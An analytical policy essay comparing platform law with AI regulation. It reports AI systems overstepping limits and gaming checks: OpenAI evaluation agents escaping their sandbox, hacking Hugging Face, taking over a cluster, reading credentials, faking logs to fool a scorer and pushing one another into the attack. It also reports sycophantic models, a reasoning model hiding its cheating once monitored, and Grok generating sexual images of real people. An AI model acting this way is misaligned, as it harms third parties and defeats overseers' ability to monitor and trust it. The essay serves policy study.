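The Act doesn't require a related system to be the smaller part of a service, so ChatGPT could be a related system of its own search feature. That is a little strange, because people normally use the phrase for something that supports a service, such as the software that ranks posts or places advertisements. But the narrow reading, which excludes the main product, has a stranger result. ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some messages and not others. A user could ask about antidepressants, get an answer based on a web search, and two messages later get worse advice from the same model without a search. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI's duty would cover only the first answer.

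The fallback argument is probably the safer one. A model that tends to agree with whatever its users believe is likely to do so both when it chats and when it summarises web pages. OpenAI therefore could not assess the search function properly without studying that tendency, however the law classifies the chat function. Its assessment might still leave out harms that arise only in long conversations, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot. The "related system" argument matters a great deal for those harms.

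The Commission has left its own reading open, saying that the designation gives it power to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable", any related system. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show which reading the company has adopted, and the Commission can then accept that reading or object to it. But the Commission may have to define "related system" sooner, in its case against X.

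### Grok's images and three governments

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X posted photographs of real people, including children, and asked Grok to undress them. Grok often did so and published the results on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

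India, the EU and the United States all reacted, but under quite different laws.

| | Legal hook | Deadline | Remedy sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | The 2021 intermediary rules and Section 79 | 72 hours to report back, later extended to 7 January 2026 | Removal of the images, action against users and a review of Grok, with loss of safe harbour as the threat | In January, officials said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts |
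| **EU** | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | None for finishing the case | Proper assessment and reduction of Grok's risks; a fine is possible | Still open on 3 December 2026 |
| **US, federal** | The Take It Down Act of 2025 | 48 hours after a victim's request, from 19 May 2026 | Removal by the platform; prosecution of people who publish such images | The platform duty started after the scandal |
| **US, California** | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Five days to show what xAI had done | An end to making and distributing the images | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a formal demand on 16 January |

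India's IT ministry was the first to act. It wrote to X on 2 January 2026, seven weeks before India's rules on synthetically generated information took effect, so it had to rely on older duties about what users post. The ministry threatened X's safe harbour, which didn't suit the case well because Grok's pictures came from a model made by xAI, a company under the same owner. If a court held that the pictures were X's own content, X would never have had immunity for them. The threat was still serious because X also relies on safe harbour for ordinary users' posts.

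The EU opened its case on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It will also examine whether X was required to send the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's functions.

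Vergnolle found that X had published three yearly risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. X could defend this by arguing that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right at least for the Grok that replies to posts on X, since people can use it without leaving the site. If the Commission agrees and explains why, it will have to say what makes a system "related", which could also affect OpenAI.

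X's reports were also weak on child safety, which they did cover. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". On protecting minors, the reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and keeping children off the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph somebody else uploads.

The Commission took about 19 months from opening proceedings against the shopping site Temu to fining it. At that pace, it would decide the Grok case in August 2027. India asked for an answer within three days, which was enough time for X to delete posts but not for anyone to seriously study why Grok made the pictures.

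American federal law was the least ready. The Take It Down Act already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-made ones, but platforms did not have to remove them on request until May. In January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let the people depicted sue for damages. California already had suitable laws and used them within weeks. Private plaintiffs, including three teenagers from Tennessee, have gone further and challenged the model's design. Vergnolle cites accusations, which a court would have to test, that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

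### What they asked of the model

X can comply with a takedown order by deleting the image without changing Grok, so the next user can ask Grok for another one. The federal Take It Down Act works this way, since a platform's duty under it begins when a victim asks for a particular image to be removed.

In its letter, India's ministry demanded removals and also told X to review how Grok processes prompts, generates output and handles images, and to check its safety guardrails. The review was a demand about the model, from a government whose AI policy mostly concerns labels and takedowns. But officials described the result largely in terms of blocked items and deleted accounts, which are easy to count but are little evidence of how Grok would respond to the next request.

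California told xAI to stop creating the images as well as distributing them. That would require changing Grok or the filters around it, but the state left the company to work out how. The Commission asked whether X had considered, before millions of people could use Grok, what it might do. Of the three demands, this is the most useful for preventing the next scandal, but it concerns the company's procedure. X could write a thorough report on Grok and still accept too much risk, and the Commission would then have to argue about whether the safeguards were good enough.

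None of the regulators needed to work out what Grok's goals were. Grok did what its users asked. The users' wishes conflicted with those of the people in the photographs, and xAI had built a product that served the users. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were not missing by accident" and that the company removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. If this is correct, the images are better evidence about xAI's priorities than about how hard it is to train a model to refuse.

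xAI did restrict Grok's image tools in January, while several governments were pressing it at once, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The restrictions were also incomplete. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these could have been old pictures that nobody had deleted, so they don't prove that Grok was still making them. But guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating in public. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that the legal risks linked to Grok came to more than €460 million.

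### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU then wrote a rule for AI systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

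This rule differs from everything the three governments had used against Grok in January. It applies even if the victim hasn't found the picture, nobody has posted it, and the company has fewer than 45 million users. It still covers a type of output, but the company has to comply by changing what its system will do.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old one against X. That objection is fair for X, which the DSA plainly covers, but less persuasive for the many small sites that only make fake nudes of people. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated pictures online at the time, and many of the other cases were leftover search results or pages that advertised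 a nudification tool beside a politician's biography. Still, most of the harm the paper describes is on small sites, often outside the EU, where the DSA's risk duties do not apply. The paper also notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

In the ban's first days, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December. National authorities have to do much of the enforcement, and 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). A regulator can fine xAI, which has offices, customers and a parent company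 with shareholders, but someone who runs an undressing site from an unknown address may ignore the regulator. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on the businesses such sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies and web hosts. They also want search engines to drop a site from their results once the authorities have seized it.

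## Alignment problems that platform experience helps officials see

Grok's fake nudes mostly harmed people other than the users who asked for them. Officials who have regulated social media also know of systems that fail their own users by doing the wrong task well, and that experience helps them understand an important kind of misalignment.

### Clicks as a stand-in for what people want

A recommender is the software that chooses which posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Nobody can directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time, so companies train recommenders to predict things they can measure, such as clicks, replies and minutes watched. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user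 would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose an app gives a post one point for every like and ten for every reply. It shows 100 people three posts and asks whether they want more like each one, counting yes as 1, no as −1 and indifference as 0.

| Post | Likes | Replies | Engagement points | Yes | No | Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at a rival party | 5 | 6 | 65 | 25 | 45 | −20 |
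| A friend's baby photos | 30 | 2 | 50 | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| A notice about new bus routes | 8 | 1 | 18 | 50 | 10 | +40 |

If the screen has room for two posts, the engagement ranking shows the insult and the baby photos, which total 115 points. The survey ranking shows the baby photos and the bus notice, which total 68. An engineer who sees only the points will think the first feed is much better, although its survey score is 30 and the second feed's is 90.

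A moderator would find nothing to remove, since the insult is lawful, and the software ranked the posts as the company told it to. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter. A company that sells advertising may be content with a feed that keeps people arguing, so its recommender can be aligned with its developer but not with its users.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

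Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter. They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

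The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the newest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations (a common measure of how much scores vary). The political tweets it chose were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other side, and users valued them less, by 0.18. But across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so what people did differed from what they said they wanted mainly when the tweets were political.

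Asking users what they want isn't a complete solution either. When the researchers re-ranked each person's feed by that person's survey answers, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

The study captured the feed at one moment, and its volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. An official can therefore cite good evidence that a feed was optimized for something other than what its users wanted, but much weaker evidence that the feed made the country more divided.

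### From clicks to thumbs-up

Chatbots can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's café and asks a chatbot about the plan. The user may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to a warning about the rent. If the developer trains the model to get more thumbs-ups, the model may learn sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

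OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training makes the model more likely to give answers that score highly on a set of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

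Platform regulators would recognise how the checks before release failed. A small number of users tried the new model and, judging by the figures, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good figures, and it went ahead. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later called the release a mistake and promised to block launches over such behaviour, even when user trials look good.

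Later research found sycophancy well beyond that one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of the tested Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

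Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The second figure measures stated intentions, and some participants may have apologised anyway. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again. A company that tracks only satisfaction and return visits would count this as a success, as the engineer did with the feed that included the insult.

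### Where sycophancy comes from

The likeness to social media can mislead officials about what causes sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three openly documented models through their training. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text, then on written examples of good answers, and finally on people's choices between pairs of answers. Before that last stage, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after it. The last stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small models, and OpenAI's account concerns a particular signal from live users, so both explanations could be right.

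*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In a test of 14 chatbot models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

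An official who sees sycophancy only as a way to chase engagement would ask a developer about its thumbs-up data. These two studies suggest also asking who chose the example answers and what the chatbot remembers about its users.

### State laws and the exemptions companies want

In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional output, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. Eight states also cited sycophancy when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. These complaints concern a tendency across many conversations, so deleting one answer would not resolve them.

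State legislators have mostly asked for less. An early version of California's SB 243, a bill by state senator Steve Padilla, addressed the incentive directly by barring operators from using a chatbot to boost engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version without that ban in October 2025.

Oregon passed a chatbot law, SB 1546, in March 2026, and legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho considered very similar bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes what such bills usually require. A chatbot must regularly tell users that it isn't human, its operator must prevent output that prompts suicidal thoughts, and there are extra rules for children, such as a ban on sexual content. The six bills differed from Oregon's law in three main ways:

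- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could cover popular ones from Meta and Google.
- They limited victims' right to sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company must treat a user as a child. Arizona's bill, for example, covered only account holders who are minors.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. It did not answer Transformer's questions about whether it had helped write them. In September, companies were still seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

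The exemption for built-in chatbots is the hardest to defend, because a model doesn't become less sycophantic when a company puts it inside a social network. It may become more sycophantic, since the network can supply the kind of user profile that increased inappropriate agreement in the Meta study. The industry has a better argument about age checks, which the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, says companies can't use to verify that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy. A rule against sycophancy that protected adults too would avoid this problem.

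Other proposals vary in how much they would change the product itself. The federal CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents control children's use, as Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports. It would leave the model as it is. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks for a federal ban on "gamified rewards" for minors, so even Google accepts some limits on design. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, goes further, with design duties tied to compulsive use and emotional dependence.

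Campaigners for platform reform had recommended this emphasis on design well before these bills. In *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*, published nine days after the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) argued that the most effective social media bills dealt with how companies build their products rather than with content. The GPT-4o episode supports their argument, because OpenAI could not have fixed its model by deleting flattering answers one at a time.

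### The Model Spec and community standards

Platforms have also tried several ways of letting outsiders check on them, beginning with published rules. When an AI developer publishes rules for its model's behaviour, outsiders can see what the developer intends the model to do, which is a basic question in alignment. Without that information, they can't tell whether something the model does is a fault or the developer's decision.

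In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), who are members of the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, call AI companies' rules "paper-thin". They note that Meta's community standards for Facebook and Instagram run to about 80 pages, while the use policy for its AI is just over three. They also point to OpenAI guidelines of just over 1,000 words, which is a little unfair because OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a much fuller description of how it wants its models to behave.

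An outsider can judge whether Meta was right to remove a user's post by comparing the post with the relevant community standard. Checking whether OpenAI's own model follows the Model Spec requires testing it on many conversations, because one bad answer may be a fluke.

OpenAI has published such a test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, in 87 per cent. But an OpenAI model grades the responses, the prompts are mostly simple everyday requests, and the scores count trivial and dangerous lapses equally. The test also dates from March 2026, before OpenAI rewrote the Spec.

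The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and drops most of the old rules on style. The reason OpenAI gives in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

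That is a sensible aim, but it may make the Spec harder to check. One of the March prompts tells the model to write a single haiku whatever the user asks, and anyone can check whether it did, but two fair-minded readers could easily disagree about whether an answer showed care. Worked examples could narrow the disagreement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Carozza and Nossel expect difficult cases to trouble AI companies as they troubled platforms, since both have to draw the same awkward lines when they ban "impersonation" or "disinformation".

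The Spec also contains promises that an auditor cannot test by talking to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) mentions a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI was plainly trying to avoid the platforms' mistake. To check whether it keeps this promise, an auditor would have to see the reward signals and the figures managers use to choose between versions of a model.

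Carozza and Nossel also want chatbot users to be able to object to an answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a person. This would help someone like the businessman whom a chatbot falsely calls a convict. It would do little about sycophancy, because people seldom complain about being told they are right. On whether rules worked on platforms, they say that automated removal has become more accurate and that even X still takes down child exploitation. But they belong to the system they are judging, and they offer no measurements.

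### Audits, access and reports

An independent audit can show whether a model behaves as its developer says. The study by Milli and colleagues is good evidence that outside audits can work on platforms, since it found a pattern that no single user could have seen in their own feed. The DSA's compulsory audits began only in 2024, so there is less evidence about them.

Chatbots are easier to audit than feeds in one respect, because a researcher can ask several models the same question, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11. That advantage shrinks as chatbots remember more about their users, so auditors will need test accounts with realistic histories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill, would require independent safety tests before children can use a system. An auditor with a sycophancy test could have challenged OpenAI's favorable user data before the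 GPT-4o release.

Access helps outside researchers study why a model behaves as it does, which is a harder question. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the three models' developers had released most of the training data and versions of the models from each stage. OpenAI doesn't release these materials for ChatGPT.

Researchers' access to platforms has corrected mistaken beliefs as well as exposed faults. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment in which Twitter worked with academics and gave some of about two million users a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, which fits poorly with the complaint that its feed buried conservatives. The experiment found no evidence that the algorithm amplified extreme groups. But such work depended on the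 company's goodwill, which is a good reason to require access to AI systems by law. Carlton and Neikrie proposed this in 2023 and wanted the access to include training data.

Transparency reports can show how often a problem occurs in real use. The Oregon-style bills, for instance, require operators to tell state authorities about referrals of users to mental health resources. A rising number could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, so the count needs an explanation. Bills in other states would require plans instead of counts. Illinois legislators have debated making developers publish a child protection plan, with civil penalties for violations, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that the White House opposed a similar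 bill in Utah as "unfixable".

The platforms' record is least encouraging here, as X's failure to assess Grok in its risk reports showed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was far more useful to outsiders than a count would have been. In it, OpenAI named the reward signal it had added, described its testers' warnings and admitted releasing the model anyway. But OpenAI wrote the account voluntarily, after a public embarrassment. A law could require a similar account whenever a developer withdraws a model because of its behaviour. This would add little work, since the developer already has to investigate what went wrong.

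## Alignment problems that platform rules miss

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached a huge number of people before the company withdrew it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on a model the public had never used caused a more serious incident by breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The break-in is a good test of platform law because investigators have described the agents' behaviour in unusual detail, and officials in Brussels and several American states had to decide which of their laws applied.

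### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had also switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyber-attacks, so that it could see the models' full ability.

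Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that agents stuck on them seldom gave up. They found ways onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they organised large joint projects to deceive it. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised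 that the attack went beyond their assignment and joined in anyway.

None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted their early answers and passed.

The agents behaved like the coding agent with the doctored test, but on a far larger scale. They tried to get a passing score rather than show the skill OpenAI wanted to measure, and OpenAI's training had probably encouraged them to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that had to recreate a program. The agent exploited a flaw to read the original program, copied it and received the reward.

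OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw them reaching the internet in late May, and staff who received an alert on 27 June decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. It also told the police and other authorities, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

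### Five questions from platform law

An official with long experience of social media would probably start with the five questions in this table.

| | India: Section 79 and the IT Rules | EU: Digital Services Act | US: Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there an intermediary?** | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, which was running its own agents | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, which offered the test to nobody as a service | Hugging Face; OpenAI gets no shield, because a claim about a break-in does not treat it as a publisher |
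| **Is there published content?** | Very little: some private test data that agents copied into a public dataset | The same data, if publishing it was illegal | The same data |
| **Is there a user?** | Only if OpenAI counts as the user behind its agents | Only if OpenAI does, since a "recipient of the service" must be a person or a company | OpenAI, if the law treats it as the source of the data |
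| **Is there a complaint?** | Hugging Face had plenty to complain about, but the rules deal with complaints about content | The same problem: users' notices concern illegal content | A complaint creates no duty |
| **Is there something to take down?** | The copied dataset, within three hours of an official notice | The copied dataset, once Hugging Face knows that it is illegal | Nothing that Section 230 requires anyone to remove |

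Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, was the only clear intermediary. It stores what other people upload, so an official could tell it to delete the copied data, and Section 230 would probably protect it if somebody sued over that data. Platform law therefore has more to do with Hugging Face than with the company that built the agents. At most, officials could use it to get one dataset removed, after the agents had already run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

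The agents' message board looks more like a social network, since it had thousands of posts and a few agents that organised the rest. But no human used it, and OpenAI didn't know for weeks how important it had become. A rule about what a company must do with its users' posts doesn't fit a board where the company's own software writes every post.

### Whether the AI Act reaches an unreleased model

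The EU's AI Act looks much more suitable than platform rules because it deals with models, and the Commission counts loss of control and "cyber offense" among the Act's systemic risks (Fortune, 2026). But The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties, such as reporting serious incidents, begin once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was never put on the market.

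The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not put on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world tests, according to MLex (2026), but the law is unclear about what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

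Other experts think the Act's existing text is sufficient. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that starts operating in the real world. Andrš (2026) also warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the law.

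Uuk's argument is persuasive about the attack, but less so about the weeks before it. The Act's main purpose here is to make a developer assess and reduce the danger in advance. If the duties started only when an agent escaped, they would start with the failure they exist to prevent. The Commission's theory of internal use avoids this problem, but it stretches the Act's wording. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. It is hard to see how an American company does that by testing a model on its own computers.

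The Commission may be able to bring a narrower case about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, which also took part in the attack. No research exemption covers a model that is already on sale. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes only roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol, so a case about Sol alone would miss most of what went wrong.

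### What Brussels has asked

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with the two companies. Anthropic's Claude had also reached the internet during tests and got into three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies around the world on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

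Constantin reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (*'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). One question was whether companies run their models in environments they can't break out of. Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more.

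In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The last question is about alignment, and a regulator who thought only about content would have had little reason to ask it.

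Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A European Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines can reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

The Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that the AI Office's strongest penalty is a fine and that it cannot keep a model off the European market. But an open letter that Uuk describes lists removal from the market among the Commission's powers. The disagreement hardly matters for the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never sold it and an order to withdraw it from sale would change nothing.

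### Systems that only their developers use

Platform law deals with what reaches the public, but most of the dangerous behaviour in this case happened out of public view. Between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. If they had done only this, there would have been no outside victim and perhaps no public announcement.

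Such incidents may be fairly common. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. Andrš adds that internal use is likely to matter more in future because companies increasingly rely on AI systems to do AI research. A model that falsified the results of safety experiments could affect every later model its developer built, even if none of its output was published.

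A developer could reply that testing has to be risky, because nobody can find out whether a model will break its rules without giving it a chance to. This is a good reason to protect research from rules designed for products, and it probably explains why the AI Act has an exemption. But the argument holds only if the test stays contained. If a company's test can damage other people's computers, those people have as much interest in the company's precautions as any customer does.

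### Systems that deceive their evaluators

Platform audits rely on the platform's records. A company may hide things from its auditor, but even a feed that ranks posts badly does not falsify the evidence of how it ranked them. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records by developing a way to show one command while they ran another. METR found this method in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

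The altered entries METR found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt adds that the agents' behavior only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people rather than the automatic scorer. But METR could not rule out having missed cleverer alterations, which would be harder to spot. It also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

An auditor of such a system therefore needs records that the system cannot change. None of the three platform laws requires such records, because their drafters had no reason to think of them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for advanced models comes closer, since it warns evaluators about deception.

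### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the incident. In one exchange, an agent hesitated because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face might do real harm. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined the attack.

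OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In its records, it found rare cases in which agents collaborated without having any tools for doing so. Often one agent left a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself, and others saw it and realised they could use the system to collaborate. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The company believes the habit came from other training that taught agents to work together on the same task. Because OpenAI was reviewing its own past records, its findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide that one agent's cheating causes another's.

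Officials who have studied how rumours spread online will find some of this familiar, but their usual remedies would not work as well. When a social network suspends the account that started a rumour, the remaining users are different people who can judge for themselves. Most of the agents on OpenAI's board were copies of one model, so a company that removed the ringleader would still have hundreds of others with the same tendencies, any of which could take over. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and removing one agent would not change that.

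Testing agents one at a time can miss cheating that occurs when they interact. An agent that rarely cheats alone would pass, and its developer would learn how it behaves with other agents only by testing them together.

### Why deletion leaves the goal in place

OpenAI had already removed the agents' messages once, more or less by accident. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, so engineers closed a known security hole and rebuilt the system that stored the messages, which wiped the board. After the evaluation resumed, agents had a new board running by 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it. Deleting the posts had not changed the model's inclination to look for help or made the tasks possible.

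A laboratory experiment shows how a developer can make things worse by concentrating on what a model writes. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. The experiment went roughly like this:

1. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and it often stated plainly that it was going to cheat.
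2. A second model read this reasoning and flagged the plans to cheat.
3. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning gave such a plan away.
4. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its intentions and carried on cheating.

When researchers penalised incriminating text in training, most of it disappeared, and they lost their best warning. Unlike deleting a post or filtering a chatbot's answers, penalising text in training changes the model. A filter leaves the model as it was, so it gives even less reason to expect the model's aims to change.

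Filters are still useful when a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a cyber-attack, because blocking the answer prevents the harm whatever the model's goals are. They do much less against an agent that runs commands, because it may have finished before anyone reads what it has written. OpenAI has since said it will use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, so it can step in sooner. That should help, as long as the company doesn't also train its models to make their reasoning look harmless.

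### Why user numbers are a poor trigger

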